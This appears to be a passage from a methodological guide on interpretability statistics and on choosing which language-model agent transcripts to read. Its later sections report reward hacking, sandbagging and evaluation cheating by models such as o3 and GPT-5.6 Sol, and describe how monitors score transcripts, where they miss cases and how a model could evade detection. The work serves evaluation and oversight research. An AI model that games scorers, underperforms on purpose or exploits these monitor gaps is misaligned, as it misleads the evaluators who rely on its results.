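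The analyst should also fix the similarity measure and the number of neighbours before seeing any of the model's answers. If a behaviour occurs in half of the relevant cases, there is only a 2% chance that it will appear in 15 or more of 20 independent neighbours. But if the analyst tries five measures that return unrelated lists, the chance that at least one list reaches 15 rises to 10%, and the analyst will be tempted to report that one. Adding neighbours until the count looks high also makes a misleading result more likely.

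It helps to work from near cases to far ones, with a set number at each distance. For a question that asks about both knives and pizzas, the plan might look like this:

| Distance | Cases | If the behaviour disappears here |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | The same question and picture, slightly cropped | It depended on accidental details |
| Near | The same question about other pictures with pizzas but no knives | Something in the first picture mattered |
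| Further | "Both X and Y" with other objects | It is specific to knives or pizzas |
| Far | The same request without the word "both" | It depends on that word |

There is little point in reading the more distant cases unless the behaviour holds in the nearest ones. If it does, the more distant cases show how widely it applies.

The analyst also needs cases where the behaviour should not occur. Suppose the model wrongly answers "yes" to 8 of 20 questions (40%) that ask whether both of two objects are present. If it also answers "yes" to 40% of questions about a single missing object, the word "both" does not explain the errors.

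### Neighbours that cannot confirm the pattern

In VisQA's first knife example, an attention head linked the word "knife" mostly to fruit. An analyst might search for the 20 instances in which this head most clearly links a noun to the wrong object. All 20 would have the pattern even if only 25 instances in a set of 1,500 had it, because the search selects for it. Instances retrieved by their attention pattern therefore can't show that the pattern is common.

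The analyst can use the same list to test something else, such as whether the model answers wrongly more often when the head attends to the wrong object. This requires a second list of instances in which the head attends to the right object. To measure how common the pattern is, the analyst should select instances by another property, such as the wording of the question, and count how many have the pattern.

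Some similarity measures introduce this circularity in a way that is harder to notice. Last-token hidden states partly reflect the answer the model is about to give, and gradient cosine reflects the label, so under either measure the neighbours of a wrong "yes" will probably include many other "yes" cases. The analyst should also leave the original instance out of the count, since they already knew its result when they formed the hypothesis.

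### Both knives and pizzas

In VisQA, Jaunet and colleagues followed up one of their single cases with a count. The question was "Are there both knives and pizzas in this image?", and the image had no knives. The model wrongly answered "yes", the most frequent answer. It correctly answered "no" when asked only about knives, and also when "knives" and "pizzas" were swapped. They inferred that the model ignores the first noun in questions with "and".

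The attention maps suggested a possible cause. The heads that process the question gave little attention to the word "and", while many of them focused strongly on "both". When the researchers pruned 19 of these heads, the model answered "no" whichever noun came first. They then pruned the same heads for all 34 questions in their evaluation set that contained "and". The counts below are calculated from their reported percentages and rounded to the nearest whole number.

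| | Original order | Nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|
| All heads working | 62% (21 of 34) | 64% (22 of 34) |
| 19 heads pruned | 76% (26 of 34) | 74% (25 of 34) |

This was a sensible next step, and choosing questions by a word they contain avoids the circularity of choosing them by attention. But the 14-point improvement comes from a net change of five questions. A sign test can show how easily chance might produce this. It ignores the questions where pruning made no difference to whether the answer was right, and asks how lopsided the remaining changes are. If pruning corrected five answers and spoiled none, the two-sided p-value is:

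2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.06

That is the most favourable possibility. If pruning corrected seven answers and made two correct answers wrong, the net change is still five, but p is 0.18. With the nouns swapped, the net change is three questions and p is at least 0.25. The two versions also can't be combined into 68 independent questions, because they use the same pictures and objects.

The knives question may be one of the 34. If so, it should be removed, because the researchers already knew that pruning corrected it. Removing it would leave a net change of four and a p-value of at least 0.125.

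The pruning may still have had an effect. An improvement of 14 points would be large if it held up, but 34 questions are too few to tell whether it would. More should be easy to find. If the 34 come from VisQA's default set of about 1,500, about 2% of questions contain "and". At that rate, the roughly 51,000 questions in GQA-OOD's validation set would include more than 1,000 that contain it.

### What the pruning would need as a control

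A larger sample would not explain why pruning helped. The researchers disabled 19 of the model's 136 attention maps, and disabling a different 19 might have changed the answers too. Li and Subramani (2026) control for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They disable the components that seem important for a task, then compare the result with that of disabling a random set of other components, matched in number and type. Only the difference between the two results counts as evidence about the chosen components. For VisQA, the analyst could prune many random sets of 19 other heads that process the question and count how often the model answers at least five more questions correctly.

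Pruning might also make the model answer "no" more often in general, which would correct its answer to the knives question and to any other question where it wrongly answered "yes". To check, the analyst could count the "no" answers before and after pruning, and calculate accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and questions whose correct answer is "no". Running the pruned model on questions without "and" would show whether the improvement is specific to that word.

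Overall accuracy is also a poor test of the claim that the model ignores the first noun. If the claim is true, swapping the nouns corrects the answer when only the object originally named second is present, and makes it wrong when only the object originally named first is present. With similar numbers of each case, overall accuracy hardly changes. The change from 62% to 64% fits this claim, but it also fits a model whose answers don't depend on word order.

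Looking only at questions where exactly one of the two objects is in the picture would be more informative. When the nouns are swapped, a model that ignores the first noun should reverse its answer nearly every time, while a model that answers "yes" whenever it finds either object should never reverse it.

### A mirror or a sofa

The mirror example from VisQA tests consistency by keeping the same picture and changing the question. The model chose "mirror" over "sofa" but then answered that the image contained no mirror. Jaunet and colleagues suspect that the first answer was just the usual one for that question.

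Another explanation is that the model had weak evidence of a mirror, enough to prefer "mirror" to "sofa" but not enough to answer "yes". It may also tend to answer "no" whenever it is asked if an object is present. One reworded question can't distinguish between these explanations, but a small set of pictures could.

Suppose the analyst collects 20 pictures of mirrors and 20 of sofas and asks "Is this a mirror or a sofa?" about each. A model that always gives the common answer will say "mirror" for the sofas too. A model with weak but real recognition will usually say "sofa" for them. The analyst can then ask whether each sofa picture contains a sofa. If the model often answers "no" even though it chose "sofa" in the first question, it probably has trouble with yes/no questions, not with mirrors.

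The sample size here is the number of pictures. Five rewordings of a question about one picture of a mirror may show that the model's answers about that picture are unstable, but they provide little evidence about other mirrors.

### What twenty neighbours can show

If a behaviour has a true rate of p and the neighbours are independent, the chance of not seeing it in any of n neighbours is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 20 neighbours, this chance is 5% when p is about 14%, so an analyst who finds no occurrence in 20 neighbours can't rule out a behaviour that affects about one case in seven. Finding none in 100 would lower this limit to 3%. By the same calculation, if all 20 neighbours show the behaviour, its true rate could still be as low as 86%.

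For counts in between, the Wilson interval works well with small samples:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table shows how the interval narrows when the observed share stays at 80%.

| Occurrences | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

Twenty neighbours are enough to distinguish a behaviour that nearly always occurs from one that hardly ever does, but not one that occurs 60% of the time from one that occurs 90% of the time.

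These figures assume independent cases, and close neighbours often aren't independent. GQA-OOD has more than five questions per picture, so a search for similar instances could easily return several questions about the same photograph. A standard correction gives the effective number of cases:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of cases in each cluster, such as the questions about one picture, and ρ is the correlation between their results. Suppose the 20 neighbours consist of five questions about each of four pictures, with a correlation of 0.5. The effective number of cases is 20 / 3, or about 6.7. If the behaviour occurred in none of them, its true rate could still be as high as 36%, compared with 14% for 20 independent cases. If the questions about each picture always gave the same result, there would effectively be four cases, and the limit would be 53%.

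The analyst may not know the correlation, but they can remove near-duplicates before counting, or keep one randomly chosen question per picture.

### Correcting for a ranked sample

The 20 nearest neighbours are also not a random sample of the cases the hypothesis covers, and neither are the cases at the top of a ranking by likely shortcut use. To correct for this, the analyst needs some randomly chosen cases from every part of the list.

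Suppose a list contains 1,000 ranked instances. The analyst reads 50 chosen at random from the top 100 and finds the behaviour in 30. They also read 50 chosen at random from the other 900 and find it in 2. Pooling the two samples gives 32 of 100, or 32%. But the top 100 make up half of what the analyst read and only a tenth of the list. Weighting each rate by the size of its group gives:

(100 × 30/50 + 900 × 2/50) / 1,000 = (60 + 36) / 1,000 = 9.6%

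The pooled figure is more than three times too high because each instance read from the top group represents 2 instances, while each one from the rest represents 18.

The standard error of the weighted estimate is:

√(0.1² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.9² × 0.04 × 0.96 / 50) = 0.026, or 2.6 points

This gives a rough 95% interval of 5% to 15%. Over 90% of the variance comes from the lower group, where one more occurrence would raise the estimate by 1.8 points, compared with 0.2 in the top group. An analyst who mainly wants the overall rate would therefore do better to read more of the lower group. With the same rates, reading 22 from the top group and 78 from the lower group would reduce the standard error to about 2.3 points.

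The same method works for neighbours if the analyst divides the possible cases into bands by distance and samples randomly within each band. It can't correct a sample taken only from the top of a list, because weighting can't account for a group if nobody read any cases from it.

### One neuron with several meanings

Even a strong pattern across many examples may depend on where the examples came from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* for the common method of interpreting a neuron by reading the examples that activate it most and looking for what they share.

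"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" exam​ines the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed between datasets. In a set of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In a dataset drawn from Wikipedia, they were descriptions of historical events that began with a date. In a collection of novels, they were descriptions of characters taking an object out of a pocket or bag. An analyst who had only one of these datasets would have reached a clear interpretation of the neuron and been confident in it.

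The researchers then tested how common this was, using 624,712 sentences from four datasets. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. A pattern counted only if two people found it.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets where both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Highest score on a random combination of neurons | 27 of 33 (82%) |
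| At random | 4 of 29 (14%) |

Annotators rarely found patterns in random sentences, so the patterns in the first row were not just imagined. But neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four datasets. Random combinations of neurons produced patterns as often as single neurons did, although there is no particular reason to expect a random combination to represent a concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT represents sentences. It gives sentences on similar topics similar vectors, and sentences from each dataset occupy their own region. The most extreme sentences in any direction therefore tend to be close together and share a topic, whether or not the direction represents that topic. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others also accounted for 48% of all top activations, although the illusion persisted when the researchers left these out.

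Some neurons did behave consistently. The researchers checked whether individual words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. In any single dataset, this held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce. The researchers advise testing an interpretation on several datasets. Given these figures, most interpretations based on one dataset would probably fail that test.

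Later researchers have taken some account of this. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) examines neurons that predict a particular next word, which its authors expect to be more consistent. It also reports that the top examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of The Pile, a large collection of texts from different sources. This check is useful but fairly weak, since a pattern found in two sources may still fail in a third. Reading the top examples from each source separately would be a stronger test.

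The problem also occurs with sparse autoencoders and newer models. Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat data, didn't generalise to ordinary web text. They explain why this happens with an imagined dataset in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. In that dataset, a neuron that responds to doctors can't be distinguished from one that responds to men. More examples from the same dataset would not help, because the analyst needs female doctors and men with other jobs to tell the two apart.

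### Whether mechanisms carry over to other prompts

Researchers have recently run the same kind of test on circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour. Researchers usually find a circuit using prompts written from a few templates, so it may not explain what the model does when prompts are worded differently.

The best-known example comes from the 2019 model GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". In 2023, researchers described a circuit that appeared to list the names, discard any that occurred twice and output the one left. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) added a short sentence mentioning Mary again. Both names now occurred twice, so the described procedure should have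 failed. The model still rated "Mary" more likely than "John", with about 89% confidence.

A search for the circuit behind this answer found all 26 components and all 110 connections of the original, plus 10 new connections. A version of the prompt that mentioned Mary three times added another 10. The components carried over to the new prompts, but the explanation of what they did was no longer correct. Tests on the original template alone could not have revealed this difference.

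Their experiment also shows a possible mistake in testing mechanisms on new cases. When they ran the original circuit by itself on the prompts with three Marys, its log-odds score for the correct name was much higher than the full model's (3.17 against 1.23). The circuit seemed to generalise very well, partly because isolating it had removed the connections through which the extra mentions of Mary would have interfered.

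Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced circuits for the same task one prompt at a time. In GPT-2, the circuits fell into groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, another small model, they depended more on minor changes of wording. Across four languages, the components were often the same, but the signals between them differed. Whether a mechanism generalises can therefore depend on whether the analyst defines it by its components or by the signals between them.

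In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits' connections. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. They argue that finding one circuit for a whole task may be impractical because people can phrase the task in countless ways. They also note that circuits can change when researchers draw a new sample from the same template. An analyst comparing two templates should therefore first measure how much circuits differ between two samples from one template.

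### How far a circuit transfers

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran a broader test on GPT-2 small and two larger models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the difficulty or the kind of item involved. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on others. Their measure, faithfulness, is 1 when the circuit alone matches the full model's preference for the correct answer, and 0 when it does no better than a baseline with the circuit disabled.

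The circuits transferred in both directions in 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction in 86 and in neither in 7. A transfer counted as a failure if faithfulness fell by more than sampling noise could explain, so some of the failures may be small. In a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the circuits transferred both ways in all nine pairs, which shows that changing the prompt doesn't always change the mechanism.

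The clearest evidence for testing the most similar cases first and then more distant ones comes from a task in which the model reads a list of objects and their boxes, then says what is in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first object on the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 for that position and 0.27 for the eighth. The circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60–76% of their combined connections, while those for the first and eighth shared 41%. An analyst who tested only the first two or three positions might have concluded that one mechanism handled the whole list.

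Many transfers work in only one direction, which is a reason to test both. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on sums with three numbers also worked for sums with two, but the circuit found on two didn't work for three. Starting with the two-number sums would have suggested a narrower mechanism than starting with the three-number sums.

Pooling cases can also hide differences between their mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task, they obtained one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the combined circuit had apparently merged two mechanisms. A good average across similar cases is therefore not evidence that the same mechanism produces the behaviour in each.

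Finding the same components in many similar cases doesn't mean much either. Across six tasks and five models, Li and Subramani found that a median of 89% of the components in one example's circuit belonged to the task's core, the set of components that recurred in at least half of its examples. But with the same method, disabling another task's core did almost as much damage as disabling the task's own, with an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points. Individual neurons were more specific to a task, but a median of only 4% of those in one example's circuit belonged to the recurring core. An attention head that is active in all 20 neighbours may be active on every input, which is another reason to include unrelated cases.

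Checking whether a model uses a mechanism may be more useful for predicting failure than success. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compares sums written in digits with sums written in words. Models almost always got a problem in words wrong when they didn't use their circuit for digits, and sometimes got it wrong even when they did. If this holds for other tasks, an analyst could look for cases where the mechanism is missing to find those that will probably go wrong, but would still have to check the answers where it is present.

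### What a failure to generalise can mean

If the behaviour doesn't appear in similar cases, the hypothesis may be wrong. Suppose the model wrongly answers "yes" to 4 of 20 questions about both of two objects and to 3 of 20 about a single missing object. These error rates are similar, so the knives case was probably an ordinary error that happened to involve the word "both".

The hypothesis may also hold for only some of the cases. If the wrong "yes" appears in 16 of 20 questions with "both", but in only 3 of 20 questions with the same meaning and different wording, the behaviour is real and depends on that word. The analyst should then narrow the hypothesis and test it on new cases. The old cases can't confirm it, because the analyst used them to choose the narrower version. With ten irrelevant features to choose from, there is a 40% chance that at least one will seem to separate the successes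 from the failures at the 5% significance level.

If the behaviour appears in about half of the cases at every distance, the similarity measure may be the problem. For example, it might group questions by their wording when the behaviour depends on the size of the missing object. The analyst can compare the cases with and without the behaviour, or retrieve neighbours with a different kind of measure.

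Researchers can also group cases by which parts of the model contributed to each answer, but they need to check the results against random groups. When Rai and colleagues tried this on their variants, the grouping kept the two variants largely separate in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, which still need testing.

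A behaviour can also hold across every similar case while the proposed explanation fails. If the model keeps answering "yes" to questions containing "both", but the 19 heads attend to that word in only half of them, the analyst has found a reliable pattern in the model's answers but still needs another explanation for it.

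## Choosing which transcripts of language-model agents to read

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Its transcript records each message, tool call and result, and sometimes the model's reasoning. Transcripts can be very long. When METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it allowed the model 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task. An analyst may have time to read only four or five transcripts of that length.

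Many tasks given to language-model agents have no fixed correct answer. If the task is to make a program faster, for example, a script scores the result, and an agent can score well either by improving the program or by exploiting a weakness in the script. Researchers call this kind of shortcut reward hacking. No answer key shows which solutions relied on it.

People can also disagree about what counts as reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a coding task in which agents often tried to read the answers, wrongly believing that the task had supplied them. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but acknowledged that looking for answers that don't exist may not be cheating.

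One transcript can contain several behaviours. An agent might work honestly for an hour, try to exploit the scorer, fail, and then give up with half its budget left. METR (2025) therefore allowed several labels per transcript in MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models. It's also useful to record which messages show each behaviour and whether an exploit worked. An analyst should count every attempt when studying what a model tends to do, but needs only the successful ones to correct a benchmark score.

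### Ranking by a suspicion score

One way to rank transcripts is to have a second language model, called a monitor, score each one for signs of cheating. METR's monitor for MALT processes a long transcript in chunks. Each chunk begins with the transcript's first five messages, so that the monitor has the task as context. The monitor outputs a score from 0 to 10 and a reason.

METR tested several monitors on transcripts that people had reviewed. The best monitor had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking, meaning that it would score a random reward-hacking transcript above a random benign one 96% of the time. The best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) with a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of benign transcripts.

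These figures may be optimistic. MALT has only 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking, and the sandbagging examples come mostly from models that METR had told to sandbag. The main test also left out transcripts with other kinds of bad behaviour, which would have been harder to tell apart. Hiding the agent's reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking, probably because the evidence is in the code, but it made sandbagging harder to detect. METR suggests that finding real sandbagging might require comparing a model's performance across tasks, since a single transcript could look innocent.

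Most monitors are also hard to use for ranking because they rarely gave scores between 0 and 10. Large groups of transcripts tie, and their order within a group is arbitrary. One monitor gave a score of 0 to a transcript in which the agent had plainly interfered with the timing of its own program, so someone reading from the top of the list would never have reached it.

Combining several monitors breaks some of the ties. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes using three reviewer models in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10 for each type of cheating, and CAISI reports cases with an average of at least 5. This can exclude a case that only one model scored highly, since scores of 10, 1 and 1 average 4. An analyst searching for new kinds of cheating could rank by the highest score instead.

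CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers, because people can remove false alarms later but won't see behaviour that nobody flagged. It also recommends reading the cases reviewers disagree on, which often reveal an unclear rule. Reviewers became much more reliable on cybersecurity challenges when CAISI gave them the intended solution, because they could recognise when an agent had reached the answer a different way.

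### Scores that are too high and successes that are too cheap

An analyst can also look for results that seem too good. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with open-ended scores, METR picked out unusually high-scoring runs and read them. This doesn't work on HCAST, its larger set of software tasks, because scores are capped at 1 and many successful runs tie. METR used a monitor for the HCAST runs.

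To compare the two methods, METR applied both to RE-Bench runs by a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two cases of reward hacking, the monitor found another two, and the high-score method found another one. A standard formula from wildlife surveys estimates how many there were in total:

estimated total = (found by monitor × found by high scores) / found by both = (4 × 3) / 2 = 6

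The two methods found five cases between them, which gives an estimate of one missed case. But the formula assumes that the second method is no more likely to find a case the first one found than any other case. If both methods mainly catch blatant cases, the true number is higher than the estimate. METR concluded that its counts might be a significant underestimate.

When scores have a ceiling, the analyst can rank successes by cost:

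cost ratio = tokens used in this run / median tokens used in successful runs of the same task

If successful runs typically use 400,000 tokens and one uses 30,000, its ratio is 0.075, and it should be near the top of the reading list. Runs have to be compared within one task, because some tasks are shorter than others. If no other run has succeeded, the time a skilled person needs can serve as a rough guide. A low ratio could also mean that the model found a good approach or reproduced a memorized solution. The ranking will miss an agent that spends longer looking for a weakness than honest work would have taken.

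### Success with most of the reasoning cut off

A long transcript can hide a shortcut if the model had the answer early and then wrote out plausible reasoning anyway. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score called TRACE to detect this. The method cuts off the model's reasoning at several points, makes the model answer immediately each time, and measures how often the answer earns the reward. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept. TRACE is similar to partial-input scoring, except that it removes part of the model's own reasoning rather than part of the input.

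Here are two invented examples:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer worked out step by step | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Answer taken from a hint | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

Wang and colleagues tested the TRACE score on small language models that they had trained on maths and coding problems with deliberate loopholes. In one maths version, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. The researchers checked which responses relied on this number by replacing it with a wrong one and seeing whether the model then failed. They classed a response as reward hacking if its TRACE score was above the average for the same model before training.

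The scores here are F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found. In one test with a 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 on maths, and a much larger monitor that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. The monitor did badly because the written reasoning looked sound. TRACE also scored above 0.8 when only about a quarter of the maths training problems contained the hint, which is closer to a real dataset with one faulty source.

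The researchers then divided responses into two clusters by TRACE score and asked another language model what distinguished them. The model identified the disguised hint, which it couldn't do when the clusters came from the monitor's judgements. The researchers present this as a way to discover unknown loopholes, but their prompt told the model that cheating cases typically had hints at the beginning of the question. The result is good evidence that TRACE separated the two groups, but weak evidence that the procedure would find a loophole nobody had described.

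The method also needs adapting for agents. Wang and colleagues tested single answers of at most about 1,000 tokens, whereas an agent learns facts from its tools as it works. Cutting a transcript short removes those facts along with the reasoning. An analyst could restart the agent from several points and make it submit what it has, but this requires access to the model and a saved copy of its working files. Easy tasks will also produce high scores, so the best comparison is with the same task with the loophole closed.

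### Finding transcripts like the one already read

Once an analyst has found an exploit, the obvious next step is to read other attempts at the same task. After METR found reward hacking among high-scoring runs of OpenAI's 2025 model o3 in three groups of RE-Bench tasks, it read every o3 run on those tasks. It found far more cases, because many of the attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't produced a high score. In every run of one task, o3 eventually tried to cheat.

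Repeated runs show only how reliably the behaviour occurs on that task. To find out how widely it occurs, the analyst needs other tasks with the same exploitable feature. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's HCAST runs and roughly 30% of its RE-Bench runs. METR suggests this may be because agents could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. The two sets also differ in difficulty and in the software that runs the agent, so a better test would hide the scoring function on some RE-Bench tasks and compare the results.

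Searching by feature is easier when evaluators keep and publish their transcripts. CAISI describes how people found a loophole in SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, and then checked the public logs to see how much it had affected the leaderboard.

An analyst who doesn't know what the transcripts have in common can group them by a description of what happened. In Docent, a tool from the research laboratory Transluce, a language model first answers a question about each transcript, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and why. The model then groups the answers by cause. Transluce also suggests dividing the groups repeatedly until each group corresponds to a failure specific enough for a developer to fix.

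Transluce no longer recommends the tool's original search-and-cluster page as the main approach. The replacement, described in *Introducing Analysis Plans* (Transluce, 2026), is a sequence of database queries and reading steps. Transluce shows each step with its inputs, prompts and outputs, so another analyst can check where a conclusion came from.

The quality of these groups depends on the descriptions. Two transcripts with the same cause can land in different groups because the model described them differently, and a transcript with three behaviours may be described by only one of them. The analyst can repeat the grouping with a differently worded question and see whether the same transcripts stay together.

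A grouping can still suggest a good explanation. In an example on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, Transluce used Docent to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points lower than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The newer model ran out of time on 49% of tasks, compared with 29% for the older one. Transluce attributes the drop to these time-outs rather than to weaker ability. The difference in time-outs is large enough to explain the drop, but the newer model might have failed some of those tasks anyway. Running them again with a longer time limit would show how many it could complete.

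### Checking the tool

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped develop a similar tool, Inspect Scout, whose "scanners" search transcripts for a chosen signal, such as a refusal or a failed command. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends reading a few transcripts before designing a scanner, choosing them by length or by whether the agent succeeded. It also recommends that people check a subset of the scanner's results after the first run, with several annotators if the judgement is subjective.

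That subset must include transcripts the scanner did not flag, because checking only the flagged ones measures false alarms but not missed cases. Docent has features for the same purpose, which Transluce describes as turning a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure for the judging model and recording people's labels for comparison. Analysts can use these features to measure a judge's accuracy on their own transcripts. They should do this for each new behaviour, since a judge that is accurate on refusals may not be accurate on cheating.

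MALT includes 8,229 transcripts that METR presumes benign but hasn't reviewed. METR estimates that about 6% of them, or roughly 490, are mislabeled. An analyst who used these transcripts to test a monitor could mistake some of its correct detections for false alarms.

### One model, three time horizons

A few transcripts can change the main result of an evaluation. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ only in how they treat runs where the model cheated.

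| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

In January, METR (2026) had estimated that the error in time horizons is usually about a factor of 2 in each direction, and larger for recent models. Here, the choice of treatment alone changes the estimate by a factor of at least 24. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors.

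The estimates differ so much because the time horizon comes from a curve fitted to success rates on tasks of different lengths. In simplified form, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose β is 0.5 and a model makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, with 9 honest successes, 5 honest failures and 6 successes by cheating. The estimated time horizon then depends on how the six transcripts with cheating are scored. Counting them as failures gives a success rate of 9 in 20 and a time horizon of about 11 hours. Leaving them out gives 9 in 14 and about 52 hours, and counting them as successes gives 15 in 20 and about 144 hours.

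Each treatment also makes an assumption about what would have happened without the cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may underestimate its ability. Leaving it out assumes the remaining tasks are representative, which is doubtful if the model cheats mainly on hard tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out the cheating also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Closing the loopholes and rerunning those tasks would be better than any of the three treatments.

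METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't explain how it identified the cheating runs, but its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max describes the procedure it used for that model. A monitor based on GPT-5 checked 385 runs and flagged 27. People read those and confirmed 14 as reward hacking. METR counted the 14 as failures, which lowered the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

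The same monitor had caught 95% of known examples from other models. If it did equally well on this one, it missed about one case (14 / 0.95 is 14.7). But people had already found those known examples, so they are probably easier to detect than the rest. Any cheating the monitor misses still counts as a success in the data, so even the strictest estimate is too high.

### What the unflagged transcripts may contain

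Suppose an analyst has 10,000 transcripts, 1% of which involve cheating, and a detector that flags 80% of the cheating transcripts and 2% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheating** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Honest** | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Only 29% of the 278 flagged transcripts contain cheating, because honest transcripts are much more common. If cheating occurred in 0.1% of transcripts, only 4% of flagged transcripts would contain it. With the 87% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate from MALT, and cheating in 1% of transcripts, the share would be 15%. About half of the flags for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were correct, partly because it cheated more often, in nearly 4% of runs. The number of flagged transcripts is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model cheats, and people need to read the flagged cases.

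The 20 missed cases are much harder to find. If the analyst reads 300 of the unflagged transcripts at random, they will find 0.6 missed cases on average, with a 53% chance of finding none. They would have to read about 1,350 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

If the analyst finds no cases in a sample of 300 unflagged transcripts, the full unflagged set could still contain up to about 95 at the 95% confidence level, more than the 80 the detector caught. In METR's pilot with OpenAI, a classifier scored 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3, and OpenAI shared the 15 that scored highest and 10 chosen at random from the rest. A sample like this is useful for checking the top of the ranking, but even if all 10 random queries were clean, the rate among the queries outside the top 15 could be as high as 26% at the same confidence level.

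A second ranking can find more cases in the same reading time. If half of the missed cases were successes that used unusually few resources, and ranking by resource use put them in the top 300, reading those 300 transcripts would find ten cases instead of 0.6. The analyst would still need some random transcripts, with the right sampling weights, to estimate the overall rate.

The detector's sensitivity matters most when an analyst wants to claim that a behaviour is absent. The 80% figure is an average over the kinds of cheating used to test the detector, which might catch nearly every example of one kind and none of another. A hundred cases of the second kind could then all go unnoticed. Finding no real cases among the flagged transcripts would be strong evidence of absence if each case had an independent 80% chance of detection, because two cases would both escape only 4% of the time. An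 analyst claiming absence should therefore report which kinds of behaviour the detector can find, how often it finds them, and how many unflagged transcripts people have read.

A newer model may show less detected cheating without actually cheating less. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI detected and reported it, but says it could become more concerned if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. To check whether a fall in detected cheating is real, an analyst can take known examples of cheating, rewrite them in the new model's style, add them to its transcripts and see whether the detector still finds them. This works only for kinds of cheating that somebody has already seen.
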